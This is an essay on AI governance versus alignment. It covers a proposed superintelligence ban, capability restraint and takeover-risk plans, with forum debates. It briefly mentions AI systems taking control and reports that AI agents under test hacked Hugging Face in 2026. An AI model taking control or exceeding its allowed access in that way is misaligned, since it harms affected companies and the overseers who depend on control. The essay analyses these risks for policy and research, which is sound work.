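# Is AI Governance a Way to Buy Time for Alignment, or the Solution Itself?

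## Two views of what AI governance is for

AI governance is the laws, treaties, agencies, company rules and norms that shape who builds and uses artificial intelligence, and how. AI alignment is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of the interest in both comes from the fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, either by acting on goals nobody intended, up to taking control from people, or by giving a few people power that nobody else can check. Those who share this fear disagree about what governance is for. Some see it as a way to buy time, with rules that hold back dangerous systems until alignment research catches up. Others see institutions as the lasting answer, because a technical fix may be partial, may never arrive, or may leave open who controls the aligned systems. The two groups often support the same laws, which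 makes their disagreement easy to miss.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be one such law. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* on 3 September 2026, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bills in both houses of the US Congress later that month. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, both have gone to committee and neither has become law. The legislation combines a temporary pause on large AI systems with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would cover any system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that a new secretary for AI would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released, until a new Department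 of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

Counting operations measures compute, the specialised chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. Legislators like the measure because a company can estimate how much compute a training run will take before anyone knows what the resulting system can do. A high threshold is meant to cover only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

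Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, but the proposed ban would also cover less capable systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That threshold is close to what current AI can do. On the day of the bill's announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people across most mental work, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

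Two people could support this bill for different reasons. For someone who wants to buy time, the pause is the valuable part, because it would give alignment researchers time to study systems that aren't changing. But that supporter would object that the pause ends once the department has staff and rules, regardless of the state of alignment research. For a supporter of durable governance, meaning institutions that keep AI safe indefinitely whether or not anyone solves alignment, the pause is mostly time to set up the department. This supporter cares more about the department's continuing duties to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and enforce the ban.

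Another bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes a call by AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Alignment research could satisfy the first condition but not the second.

Whatever its purpose, a halt is limited by lead time, which is how long a developer or country can slow down before a rival catches up. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that his company would delay the main training of a new model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling that "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead can spend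 six weeks on safety work and still lead, but it would lose its lead if it spent a year and its rivals didn't stop too. This is why even people who think of alignment as the real solution need governance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for slowing, stopping or steering AI development for the sake of safety, which includes both one company's six-week delay and a worldwide ban.

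### Necessary, sufficient, finished

"Solve alignment first" and "governance is the solution" each combine several claims, and a person could accept some of them but not others. The claims concern whether solving alignment is necessary for safety, whether it is sufficient, and whether governance has an end point.

Whether safety requires solving alignment depends on whether anyone ever builds superintelligence. If nobody does, people can be safe from it with alignment unsolved. If somebody does, it is hard to see what would keep everyone safe if the system did not do what people intend. So anyone who says solving alignment is unnecessary is committed, perhaps without noticing, to limiting AI capability for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

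A forum post, *Is AI Alignment Enough?*, accepts that commitment. It takes a deliberately low bar for alignment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. An AI counts as aligned if, each time it performs a superhuman feat of engineering, the chance that it kills more than a billion people is below 50%, which is a much weaker standard than reliably doing what its users intend. The post then defines "human alignment" as a condition in which humanity refuses to build any AI above that level of risk unless people can prove beforehand that the system is aligned, and unless the task is worth the gamble. It argues that if one laboratory solved AI alignment tomorrow without human alignment, other laboratories, indifferent to the problem, would still build something lethal. If there were human alignment but no solution to AI alignment, nobody would build the dangerous system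 until the proof existed, "which may be never", and people would survive. The post concludes that human alignment is both necessary and sufficient, and that AI alignment is at best a means to it.

The argument that "human alignment" suffices is valid, but largely because the term is defined as a world in which nobody takes the gamble. The hard questions are how to reach such a world and how much harm that would do, and the post's author is pessimistic about both. The author, who was born in the Soviet Union, warns that reaching worldwide agreement quickly enough could turn out worse than extinction.

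People on the forums where much of this debate takes place disagree about whether alignment would be sufficient. In one exchange, a participant doubted that the world needs both alignment and governance, since "either a technical solution OR competent global governance would mostly suffice". The participant argued that governments able to coordinate globally could agree not to build AGI and stop anyone who tried, indefinitely. With a complete technical solution, control would rest with the researchers who built the system, and the participant mostly trusted them to point it at the good of humanity. One reply was that this means trusting whoever is in charge to turn down nearly infinite power. Another was that nobody should expect a perfect version of either, and people will have to manage with poor versions of both. The first participant did not really disagree, and thought that in practice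 the world should pursue both.

The second reply seems right to me, or at least it identifies where the claim fails. Either a technical or a political solution would do if it were ideal, but the actual choice is how to divide effort between partial versions of the two, each of which has to cover the other's gaps. The technical half of the claim also assumes that a few well-meaning researchers will hold supreme power and use it well, which is a theory of governance, though its defender did not present it as one.

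OpenAI's leaders have raised a different doubt. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman dated 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This seems contradictory if an aligned system is one that reliably does what people intend, but it may make sense if people can only intend what they can understand. Asked to reform an economy, such a system might return a plan that no human can evaluate, and whoever approved it would not know what they had authorised. Whether this is a failure of alignment or a separate problem that remains after alignment is partly a matter of definition. Either way, the limits would stay in place after the technical problem was solved.

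The two views also differ on how long limits on AI capability would last. Those who see governance as a way to buy time expect the limits to lift once researchers solve alignment. Ordinary regulation could continue, as it does for any hazardous product, because every developer would still have to use the solution and somebody would have to check that they did. Governments still regulate aviation, for example, decades after manufacturers learned to build safe aircraft. Supporters of durable governance expect some limits on capability, or at least the standing power to impose them, to last as long as the technology does. OpenAI takes a position between the two, suggesting that the limits "can evolve" as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow.

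| Position | Is solved alignment necessary? | Is it sufficient? | When do limits on capability end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build aligned AI first, then stop rivals | Yes | Yes, if the first system can stop the rest | The winner of the race decides |
| Buy time | Yes | Mostly, once every developer adopts it | When researchers solve it |
| Prohibit until conditions hold | Yes | No, the public must also agree | When both conditions hold |
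| Evolving limits | Yes | No | They loosen by stages |
| Durable governance | Only if people build superintelligence | No | Possibly never |

Few people hold only one of these views, and Amodei is a clear example. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took the buying-time view, arguing for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was emphasizing the choices of the people who build AI "and the societies that govern it". The laws he asked for, as The Business Times reported them, mix the two purposes. He wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train the next ones, which is only a delay. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to halt any model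 too strong to contain, and the need for these has no obvious end date.

### How the split came about

The top row of the table shows the oldest plan. In its simplest form, a careful group builds an aligned AI before anyone else builds a dangerous one, then uses it to stop anyone else from doing so. Yudkowsky calls the decisive step a pivotal act, and his usual example is telling the AI to "burn all GPUs", the chips AI runs on. According to a comment under *Is AI Alignment Enough?*, the plan calls for force because the careful group has perhaps six months before a careless one catches up. That is too short to persuade the world to adopt better institutions, so the aligned AI has to impose them. In this plan, alignment comes first and the AI does the governing afterwards.

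The term "pivotal act" is narrower than it sounds. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a reference work on alignment, reserves it for acts that drastically change humanity's long-run prospects, not those with only a small effect. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to using the term for measures that delay AGI by "a few years or decades". A ten-year treaty would therefore not count as a pivotal act, however useful it might be.

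*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval a passage in which Yudkowsky himself describes a serious difficulty with the plan. Ideally, the task would be modest enough for an AI to do without being dangerous, yet powerful enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and beyond what people can do today without AI. He says nobody has named such a task. The group must therefore trust a very powerful system with a very drastic task, so it must have solved alignment almost completely, in a hurry, while competing.

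Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, criticized the plan. In *Pivotal act intentions* he reported that acquaintances in the effective altruism and rationalist communities defended it, "sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously", and argued that holding such an intention harms the institution that holds it. A laboratory that plans to shut down all the others by force gives them, and their governments, a reason to race it or to stop it. He added that the successful laboratories did not seem to hold the view, so the pivotal act should not be treated as the industry's secret policy. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he kept the goal of a decisive change but proposed that many parties bring it about together. He thought this safer for relations between laboratories and militaries, but conceded that it requires solving "a ton of coordination problems", which humanity may well not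 solve.

Critch had provided a basis for this two years before Katja Grace's essay on delay. In the post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he assessed how much existing fields of AI research might each reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He argued that aligning a single system with a single user is not enough for existential safety, and that people worried about AI gave this problem too much of their attention. The world will hold many AI systems serving many parties, and each could do exactly what its owner asks while their combined actions ruin everyone, just as factories can together poison a river while each follows its owner's instructions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), the longer report behind the post, which Critch wrote with David Krueger, warns that technical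 progress may not help if people deploy it without forethought and oversight, so it pairs each research direction with its possible harmful side effects.

A good objection to this is that aligning an AI with one user may leave no further research problem, since that user could be a company or a government, and shareholders or voters could govern how it uses the AI. Critch answered that some harmful processes persist no matter which particular agents take part in them, and he said that these account for most of the probability he puts on extinction from transformative AI. His argument gives governance work a problem of its own, which remains even if alignment succeeds. It does not show that this many-party problem is harder than aligning a single system, and someone who thinks single systems are still far from aligned can accept all of it and keep working on them.

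Until about 2022, few people in these circles argued for simply slowing down AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) tried to work out why. She was writing about people who thought AI might kill everyone and had responded by trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. When that proved hard, they dismissed a slowdown because it would involve "coordinating numerous people". She objected that they treated great difficulty as a reason for great effort in technical alignment, but as a reason to drop the idea in politics. Others also turned toward slowing AI that year, including writers who urged technical researchers to switch to buying time.

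By slowing down, Grace meant reducing the general pace, for instance through lower funding; moving effort from riskier projects to safer ones; or halting a category of work until people could be strongly confident of its safety. She added that such a halt might mean "a permanent end to some systems", if they were intrinsically unsafe. Her essay, which did much to make delay respectable, therefore allowed for both views of governance. A halt that waits for evidence of safety buys time if the evidence comes but becomes a permanent ban if it never does, and nobody can tell at the start which will happen. Stephen Casper has since argued for treating AI safety as a permanent task for institutions.

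Much of Grace's evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on moral grounds, including human cloning, nuclear energy, geoengineering and a vaccine against strep A. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year by her figure, and she writes that American regulators barred human trials of a vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s. Human cloning is the most striking example, since countries avoid it without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. The list refutes the idea that nobody can refuse a profitable technology, but it is weaker against an objection she takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies while others raced ahead. Delaying a vaccine harms patients but doesn't give a rival country a military advantage. Weapons are a closer comparison,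 and Grace is less certain about them. She wonders whether nuclear and biological weapons "just aren't useful", though she also counts nuclear non-proliferation among the world's real feats of coordination.

She has a better answer to people who say that a delay is pointless if it can't last forever. They treat every force as either zero or infinite, so they see no value in a regulation that misses one dangerous project or a pause that must someday end. She says that things in the real world "often come down to actual finite quantities".

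## The case for buying time

The case for delay starts from Grace's premise that the quantities involved are finite. If researchers need more years to learn how to make the next generation of AI systems safe than companies will take to build it, each month of delay narrows the gap. The delay has to be long enough, and come at the right stage, for researchers to finish the safety work first.

Carlsmith gives the fullest current version of the argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a March 2026 essay. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He argues that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure that the systems they build at the next stage won't destroy them. Automating much of the safety research would help, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but automated researchers need time too. If opponents admit that in some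 realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down a great deal, but still oppose slowing down, he writes, their position for those scenarios is that "our plan is to die".

That is unfair to opponents who accept that such scenarios are realistic but think restraint would fail or would hand the lead to someone worse. Carlsmith knows this and spends much of the essay on which kinds of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice, which he thinks are the hard questions. His basic argument supports a more modest claim that is harder to reject, which is that people should have the ability to stop in case the evidence of danger gets stronger. He calls this "building the brakes".

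### What delay is supposed to do

The essay's model comes from *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025). In this model, each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether it stays there.

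Safety progress extends the range of AI capabilities that can be handled safely. Researchers might get better at controlling what an AI system is motivated to do, restrict its opportunities to misbehave, or make the rest of the world more resistant to attack. Risk evaluation locates the capability frontier and the safe range and forecasts how the next step would change them, using methods such as tests for dangerous capabilities or structured arguments that a system is safe. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next step would fall outside the safe range. It can come from one company's caution, limits on its chips or money, agreements between companies, laws, or even boycotts.

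Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for spotting it (risk evaluation). Restraint is their ability to stand still until they have melted the slime ahead. Explorers with a superb lamp but no patience die, while those with patience but no lamp survive but never get any further into the cave. Carlsmith calls the AI version of that second outcome "costly non-failure", in which people keep control but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. He would accept it if necessary, but would much rather have the benefits as well.

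To illustrate the effect of a delay in this model with invented numbers, suppose capability rises by 10 units a year and the safety range by 6, with the range starting 8 units ahead. The frontier overtakes the range after two years. If every developer instead stops for the first year while safety work continues, the range is 14 units ahead when development resumes, and the frontier overtakes it three and a half years later. The one-year halt postpones the danger by two and a half years, which is worthwhile, but doesn't remove it. Removing it would require developers to slow to below 6 units a year and stay there, or researchers to speed up.

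The example also depends on safety work continuing at full speed during the halt. If researchers need newer systems to study or more capable AI assistants, their progress may slow when development does. In that case, a halt gives researchers less useful time than its length suggests, and its timing matters as much as its length.

### One developer or many

Carlsmith separates restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. A developer that is ahead can slow down and spend the extra time on safety without losing its lead entirely, which he calls "burning a lead". Anthropic's six-week delay is an example, provided that its rivals are more than six weeks behind. A developer can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will pass it. It might do this because the risk of going on is too high, or because it refuses to be the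 one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It might also want to ease the race a little, or to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. A company that drops out could still produce safety research for everybody's use, and could put more of its resources into it than before.

The great advantage of acting alone is that a cautious company can do it without a treaty or an enforcer, which also reduces the danger of concentrating power. But if everyone is racing, including companies that want a lead so they can slow down later, any lead may be short. A developer that drops out of the race also leaves the others to create the danger it was trying to avoid.

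Collective restraint, in which several developers slow down because they agree to or because an outside body such as a regulator makes them, is supposed to fix this. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about doing this by law within one country, since governments routinely get private parties to do what none would do alone. He thinks a company that wants to run a risk of killing everyone should have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at least as detailed as those that governments now require for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal for the company to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified the case, which is far more than current law requires.

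The problem is much harder between countries, because there is no world government to do the certifying, and Carlsmith isn't sure anyone should want one. But he thinks people overstate the difficulty when they assume that each country gains by rushing no matter what its rival does, since a country that fears catastrophe may prefer to hold back if its rival does too.

### Standards at each stage

Carlsmith thinks the word "pause" is misleading because it suggests a single stop, during which researchers make a lot of progress, and then a restart. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer could meet and a decision each time about whether to continue. His model is the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to have particular safeguards in place before it moves to more capable systems.

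The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the general form of what it calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to get them ready. The commitment requires nothing of a developer until a model reaches the threshold, so even people who doubt that the threshold is near can agree to it.

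Carlsmith insists on a rule for restarting AI development as much as a rule for stopping it. Advocates of the most extreme restraint think only about stopping, which he calls "red-lighting". He wants a regime to also leave room for safety research, approve the next stage when developers meet the standard ("green-lighting"), and let people use harmless kinds of AI in the meantime. He suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a plan with no route to approval, though he admits that shutting everything down is simpler and could still be worth doing if the danger were extreme enough.

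He expects the standards to change with circumstances. If enforcement is leaky and unapproved projects are catching up, he says, it might make sense to change what approved projects have to show. This is probably right as strategy, but it means that when enforcement is failing, careful developers would go ahead with weaker evidence of safety because other developers have none.

Carlsmith also warns against requiring formal proof or near-total consensus before going ahead, because every year of delay has risks of its own. The scientific consensus that Hinton and Bengio asked for comes close to that standard. Whether it is too strict depends on how fast the risk from AI falls during the delay, compared with the other risks people face while they wait.

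Staged restraint makes buying time look much more like durable governance, because it needs evaluators, standards and a standing power to refuse. Carlsmith says it shouldn't assume that the problem "gets 'solved' once and for all". He still counts as wanting to buy time, because he treats a global pause as what he calls a waystation. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that restraint would in practice be too leaky to prevent it forever anyway. He guesses that a large coalition of countries that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending systems for at least a few years, which he expects to be the most valuable years for alignment research.

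### Who should do the buying

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had already applied similar reasoning to career advice in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (November 2022). They wrote that they used to tell nearly every technical person worried about AI to work on the core problems of alignment, but had changed their minds. They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on the problem and about 20% on buying time, and they wanted 40 to 60% on buying time. Among people who recruit and organise for the field, they wanted the share working on buying time to rise from about 10% to between 20 and 40%.

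They said they expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, thought alignment was unlikely to happen by default or through current approaches, and saw the field as far behind where it would be in a world that succeeds at alignment. They also had little experience of government. In their post, "buying time" mostly means persuading AI companies by holding conferences for people from rival laboratories, testing models for dangerous behaviour, and writing papers that turn abstract worries into experiments. They argued that leaders who take the danger seriously and have something concrete to do about it will publish fewer advances and hold back risky systems. They wrote little about treaties or chip controls.

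Their main argument was about differences in talent. They thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers are 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who does research adds only their own work, but one who delays AGI by a month gives every researcher another month, including the best. They also thought the skills for buying time were more common, since many junior researchers could run a good experiment or explain an argument clearly, but few could invent a new research programme. They roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research, though they were already revising that estimate.

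An extra month just before someone deploys AGI is worth more than an extra month now, because by then the alignment field will have more people, know more about the systems that matter, and may have AI assistants. By one estimate, a year of research with such assistants could be worth 5 to 10 years without them.

One commenter replied that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. On the face of it, slowing the larger group is a hundred times less efficient than adding to the work of the smaller one, so switching from research to buying time would make sense only for someone a hundred times better at buying time.

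Another commenter thought the 30,000 should drop out of the comparison. The research done before AGI arrives equals the number of researchers, times their average rate of work, times the time left. Raising any of the three by some percentage raises the total by the same percentage. An average researcher among 300 contributes about 0.3% of the total, and can match that by adding 0.3% to the time left. To match a year of research, they would need to delay AGI by a little over one day.

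These two commenters are making the same calculation. If progress depends evenly on the work of 30,000 people, delaying it by a day, or about one three-hundredth of a year, means cancelling a year's work by a hundred of them, which is the same factor of 100. The commenters disagree about how much delay one person can cause. Someone who talks capability researchers into quitting one at a time would need a hundred converts, and won't get them. Someone who helps design a test that every large developer adopts, or a rule that stops them all for a week, would exceed the one-day target several times over. A later comment in the thread similarly noted that in a larger field, a good argument can reach more people and a systematic rule can bind more of them.

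Two other replies address how realistic that leverage is. One counted only people at the frontier, perhaps 30 in alignment and 3,000 in capabilities. That leaves 270 alignment researchers free to influence about 11 people each, which the reply called a very big "if". The other argued that companies would adopt a cheap and easy way to align AI, and might even be grateful for it, but that a request to hold off building AGI goes against the interests of everyone whose ambitions or salary depend on it, and the resistance grows with their number.

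The head count gives all alignment researchers equal weight, which Larsen and colleagues rejected. If ten of the 300 each contribute as much as a hundred ordinary ones, an ordinary researcher contributes less than 0.1% of the total and breaks even by buying about seven hours a year.

Their advice that about half the field should switch depends even more heavily on this inequality. Suppose all researchers were equal, AGI were T years away, and the whole field could delay it by D years if everyone spent that period buying time. If a share x of the field switches, the research done is proportional to (1 − x)(T + Dx), which is greatest when x = ½ − T/(2D). The best share to move is therefore always below half, however good people are at buying time. With AGI ten years away, moving 40% would be best only if the whole field could delay it by fifty years. So the recommendation makes sense only if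 the people who move weren't adding much research. The authors believed that, and they thought that six to twelve months of trying often shows whether somebody has a chance of being exceptional. They conceded that it is extremely hard to tell who among the top tenth of junior researchers will be.

### The danger of doing it badly

All this arithmetic assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond wasting time. The longest reply to Larsen and colleagues came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where they published their post. He considered buying time one of the best things he could do with his own life, but thought the world would get a lot worse if more people followed the post's advice.

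Habryka's reasons were mostly about how large-scale persuasion affects advocates and their audience. He thought that a community that spends its time on advocacy is tempted to exaggerate and loses its ability to think about a confusing problem. Telling people how powerful AGI will be makes many of them want to build it so that they have a say in its use, and vague concern about safety turns into a fight over who controls AI. Some worried researchers had already gone to work on capabilities at AI companies to gain influence, and he thought this had mainly sped up AGI. He expected some people to do advocacy well, but was "very terrified" of a community of 10,000 all attempting it.

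Another reader asked why, with the world at stake, a movement shouldn't give up a little integrity to win power and recover that integrity afterwards. Habryka answered that people who become slightly less honest and clear-headed also care slightly less about being so, which leads them to become still less so. He added that somebody still has to solve alignment, which he thought was the worst kind of problem to work on without clear thinking.

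A safety researcher at an AI laboratory asked at least 19 people to make him a case for working on AI alignment, and judged that two of them gave one without a clear flaw. Many had no good answer when he pointed out that current models seemed to do roughly what users wanted and asked why larger ones wouldn't do the same. He estimated that about 50 people in the world could pass his test. He therefore thought that large-scale outreach would spread bad arguments, and the best he could say for it was that a "mass delusion" might happen to slow AI down. His results reflect one person's standard applied to a small group. Another commenter replied that a case few people can make well isn't necessarily hard to make, and guessed that they could learn to pass in one to three months. In January 2024 a reader credited the researcher with a good prediction because, as far as the reader could tell, educated,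 left-leaning people online had mostly concluded that talk of extinction was industry hype meant to win favourable regulation.

In a later conversation with another alignment researcher, Larsen accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that most of the value lies in finding out who will make which decisions and talking to those people, but he still saw some value in reaching ordinary employees. He imagined a junior employee who is running safety tests during training, sees a model's abilities rise sharply, and stops the run. The other researcher worried that once a large company requires products to pass such tests before release, teams will start building products to pass them.

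Larsen suggested that the strongest argument against buying time was one Grace also faced, that slowing the careful laboratories might let a careless rival build AGI first. In 2022, he and his co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors, and they were willing to give up some of that lead for a better chance of finding a solution. By Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American frontier companies in 2026, there is less of a lead to give up now. His request for legal limits suggests that the leaders of these companies can be persuaded that delay is worth something. It doesn't show that the 2022 campaign persuaded them, because by the time of his request they had far more capable systems.

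### How much time political will would buy

If the amount of time depends on who agrees to stop, it makes sense to plan for several levels of agreement at once. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. The lower plans rely on a "handoff", when people turn safety work over to AI systems because they can no longer keep up. The table is based on the AI-generated abstract of his post in an online catalogue, and its risk figures are his estimates of the chance that AI systems take over.

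| Plan | Political will | Lead time for safety work | What people do | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while capabilities rise slowly and under control | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate the time on safety | Between A and E |
| C | The leading company will spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff | Between A and E |
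| D | A small team inside a company, with minimal support | Less than C | Use limited compute to reduce risk, get research out of the AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff | Between A and E |
| E | Almost none | Least | Try to increase political will | 75% |

These percentages are one person's judgements. Nobody has observed a takeover or a ten-year slowdown from which to calculate them, and another careful person could give very different numbers. The takeover risk is 68 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan E, but Plan A has serious investment and cooperating governments as well as ten more years, so the difference doesn't show the effect of time alone. Ten years in which nobody worked on safety would presumably reduce the risk much less. Even with all of Plan A's advantages, Greenblatt estimates a takeover risk of about one in fourteen.

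In Carlsmith's terms, Plan C is burning a lead, while Plans A and B need governments to create a lead that no company has alone. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, because he weighs how likely each level of political will is as well as how dangerous the world would be under it. On this reasoning, the staff and leaders of AI companies matter more than diplomats. Carlsmith is more willing to bet on governments, and thinks even the most ambitious kinds of international restraint are feasible enough to deserve serious effort. But he opposes giving up alignment research to pursue them, which some advocates of a ban recommend, because he thinks that research makes the difference in some realistic futures, with and without much restraint.

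## The case that AI safety is a permanent task for institutions

Larsen's estimates and Greenblatt's plans both focus on a decisive point, the arrival of AGI in one case and a handoff to AI systems in the other. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper says that planning around such a point is a mistake. He attributes it to a belief that AGI will be either "apocalyptic or messianic" and that people will no longer control their fate after it arrives. He thinks history suggests otherwise, since transformative technologies have tested societies through a long series of developments. He adds that past AI safety research agendas mostly prepared for problems unlike those the field now faces.

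### Casper's argument

Casper sees two possible outcomes if AI transforms the world and humanity survives. Either one coalition monopolises the technology and so controls the world, or the technology spreads. He considers a monopoly unlikely because power rests on global structures that are hard to overthrow. Nuclear weapons might have let one country control the world in the 1940s, but no country did. So he plans for a world in which many groups have powerful AI.

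In that world, Casper argues, alignment is enough for safety only if system-wide effects cause no catastrophe and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. System-wide effects are harms that no single person or system causes, such as people gradually losing influence as AI takes over running society. He finds both conditions doubtful. Once the technology has spread, he considers it "almost inevitable" that some frontier developers will be malicious or reckless, and an aligned system would serve them as faithfully as anyone else. He also thinks better alignment could make things worse by speeding up AI development and making misuse more harmful.

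Casper's main example is nuclear technology. Reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to, so the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" is virtually solved. People still live in constant danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. Judging by the history of wars and engineering disasters, he also thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to begin with people who were following the best safety practices of their day.

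The nuclear example is good evidence that a technology can do exactly what its users want and still endanger everyone. It is weaker evidence for the kind of spread that Casper expects, because power can be divided among countries without the weapon being available to everyone. Eighty years after the first nuclear bombs, only nine countries have them, partly because the materials are hard to make and governments watch for attempts. Frontier AI would have to spread more widely than that before reckless developers became almost inevitable, and whether it does depends on how expensive it remains and whether governments can control the chips.

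Casper concludes that the AI safety community should put its main effort into building governments' capacity to deal with AI, increasing transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters. Capacity and preparation both depend on transparency, because an agency can't respond to an incident it never hears about, however many experts it employs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research group LawAI, examines who would have had to report such an event. It concludes that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar incidents, and that the European duty to report, which looks much stronger, also has important limits. It cites two other incidents in 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal, as signs of the same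 risk of underreporting.

One premise of *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI policy, is that governments need years to build the institutions to govern transformative AI, so society can't wait until the technology exists to start building them. This argument doesn't depend on Casper's view that the task is permanent, since even a ten-year delay would require the same inspectors and reporting rules from its first day.

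Casper also has an explanation for why the field concentrates on alignment. Its members are mostly technical people, who naturally turn to technical problems. AI companies also benefit from the view that AI itself is the danger and that the remedy is for them to build and align it first, which could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments. That is a reason to be suspicious of the companies' emphasis on alignment, but it isn't evidence that the technical problem is easy. Since then, some company leaders have departed from this pattern, as Altman and Brockman did when they proposed limits on even aligned superintelligence.

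### Can institutions do without alignment?

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, gave Casper the most detailed reply. He asked who believes that solving alignment would be enough, and said that he and practically every alignment researcher he could think of often talk about the non-technical problems. Casper answered that he was going by what people do, and that much of the community behaves as if alignment were enough, including most of those who work on supervising advanced systems, understanding their inner workings and detecting deception. Byrnes called this circular, since people who work on technical problems will of course be found working on them. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left technical alignment for governance. Another commenter said that he worked on technical safety because he was best at it, but gave almost all his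 donations to governance.

The more important disagreement was about whether alignment is necessary. Byrnes argued that without it, people will eventually have a recipe for "summoning more and more powerful demons" that don't care whether humans live or die. He expects the recipe to spread and to be very profitable to use. In his view, humanity can avoid extinction only by never building superintelligence, or by both inventing adequate safety practices and making sure that everyone follows them, and he thinks all of these are very hard. An institution that can supervise companies may be unable to control a system that is smarter than its supervisors and doesn't share their aims.

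Casper replied that he doesn't think safety requires getting better at alignment, because it is "more likely than not that we're already sufficiently good at it". So his case against more alignment work depends on a technical judgement that his original essay never states outright. Byrnes strongly disagreed but called the position at least coherent. He suggested that Casper should have written two posts, one with the good news that alignment is easy and one with the bad news about governance, the second of which Byrnes would have agreed with.

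Byrnes thinks the two kinds of work are complements. His example is the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which he says still studies potential pandemic viruses under biosafety level 2, precautions he considers inadequate. He doesn't think this made it a waste to invent level 4, the strictest standard. In his view, some people should make the strict precautions cheap and easy to use, while others campaign for laboratories to adopt them and others argue against doing the research at all. Casper agreed that such precautions are good to have and said he was not arguing against having alignment solutions. He was speaking mainly to the frontier companies and their allies, whose focus on alignment he thinks is out of proportion to its usefulness.

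That answer leaves a much narrower disagreement about where the next researcher or dollar would do the most good, and Casper could be right about that even if alignment is necessary. But if Byrnes is right about the demons, an extra alignment researcher is worth far more than Casper supposes, and the argument about how to divide effort again depends on how good current methods are.

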